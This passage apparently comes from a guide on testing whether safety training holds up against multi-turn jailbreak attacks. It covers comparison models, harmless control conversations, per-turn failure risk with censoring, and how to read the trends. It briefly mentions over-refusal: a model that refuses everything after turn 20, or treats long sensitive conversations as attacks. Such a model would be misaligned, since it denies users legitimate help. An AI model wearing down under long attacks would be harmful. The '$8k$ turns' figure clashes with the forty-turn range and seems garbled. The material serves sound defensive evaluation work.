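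For comparison, the developer should train a second model on conversations of up to $8k$ turns, using the same total number of tokens. If both models did equally badly at forty turns, the attack might be too strong for the method. If only the model trained on short conversations did badly, its protection would have failed to extend to longer ones.

The test also needs harmless conversations at every length, because otherwise a model that refused everything after turn 20 would look perfect. *SafeDream* (2026), which presents a method for detecting attacks early, has a good way to make these conversations. For each attack, a language model writes a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, and three classifiers check every turn. A model that had learned to treat long conversations about sensitive subjects as attacks would refuse too many of these.

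The number of conversations matters as much as their length. If 500 conversations reach turn 20 and the risk of failure is 0.1% per turn, only about ten will fail between turns 21 and 40. Ten failures are enough to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, but not to measure small changes. Testers should therefore report the risk for blocks of turns, with margins of error, and treat conversations that reach the turn limit without failing as censored.

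If the risk of failure at each turn kept falling through turn 40, for each kind of goal and without more refusals of harmless requests, that would be good evidence that the training prevents failure in conversations of the length people commonly have. If the risk stayed flat, that would mean the training had only delayed failure. If the risk fell up to turn 5 and then began to rise, the likely cause would be the length of the training conversations, and the developer could test that by making them longer.
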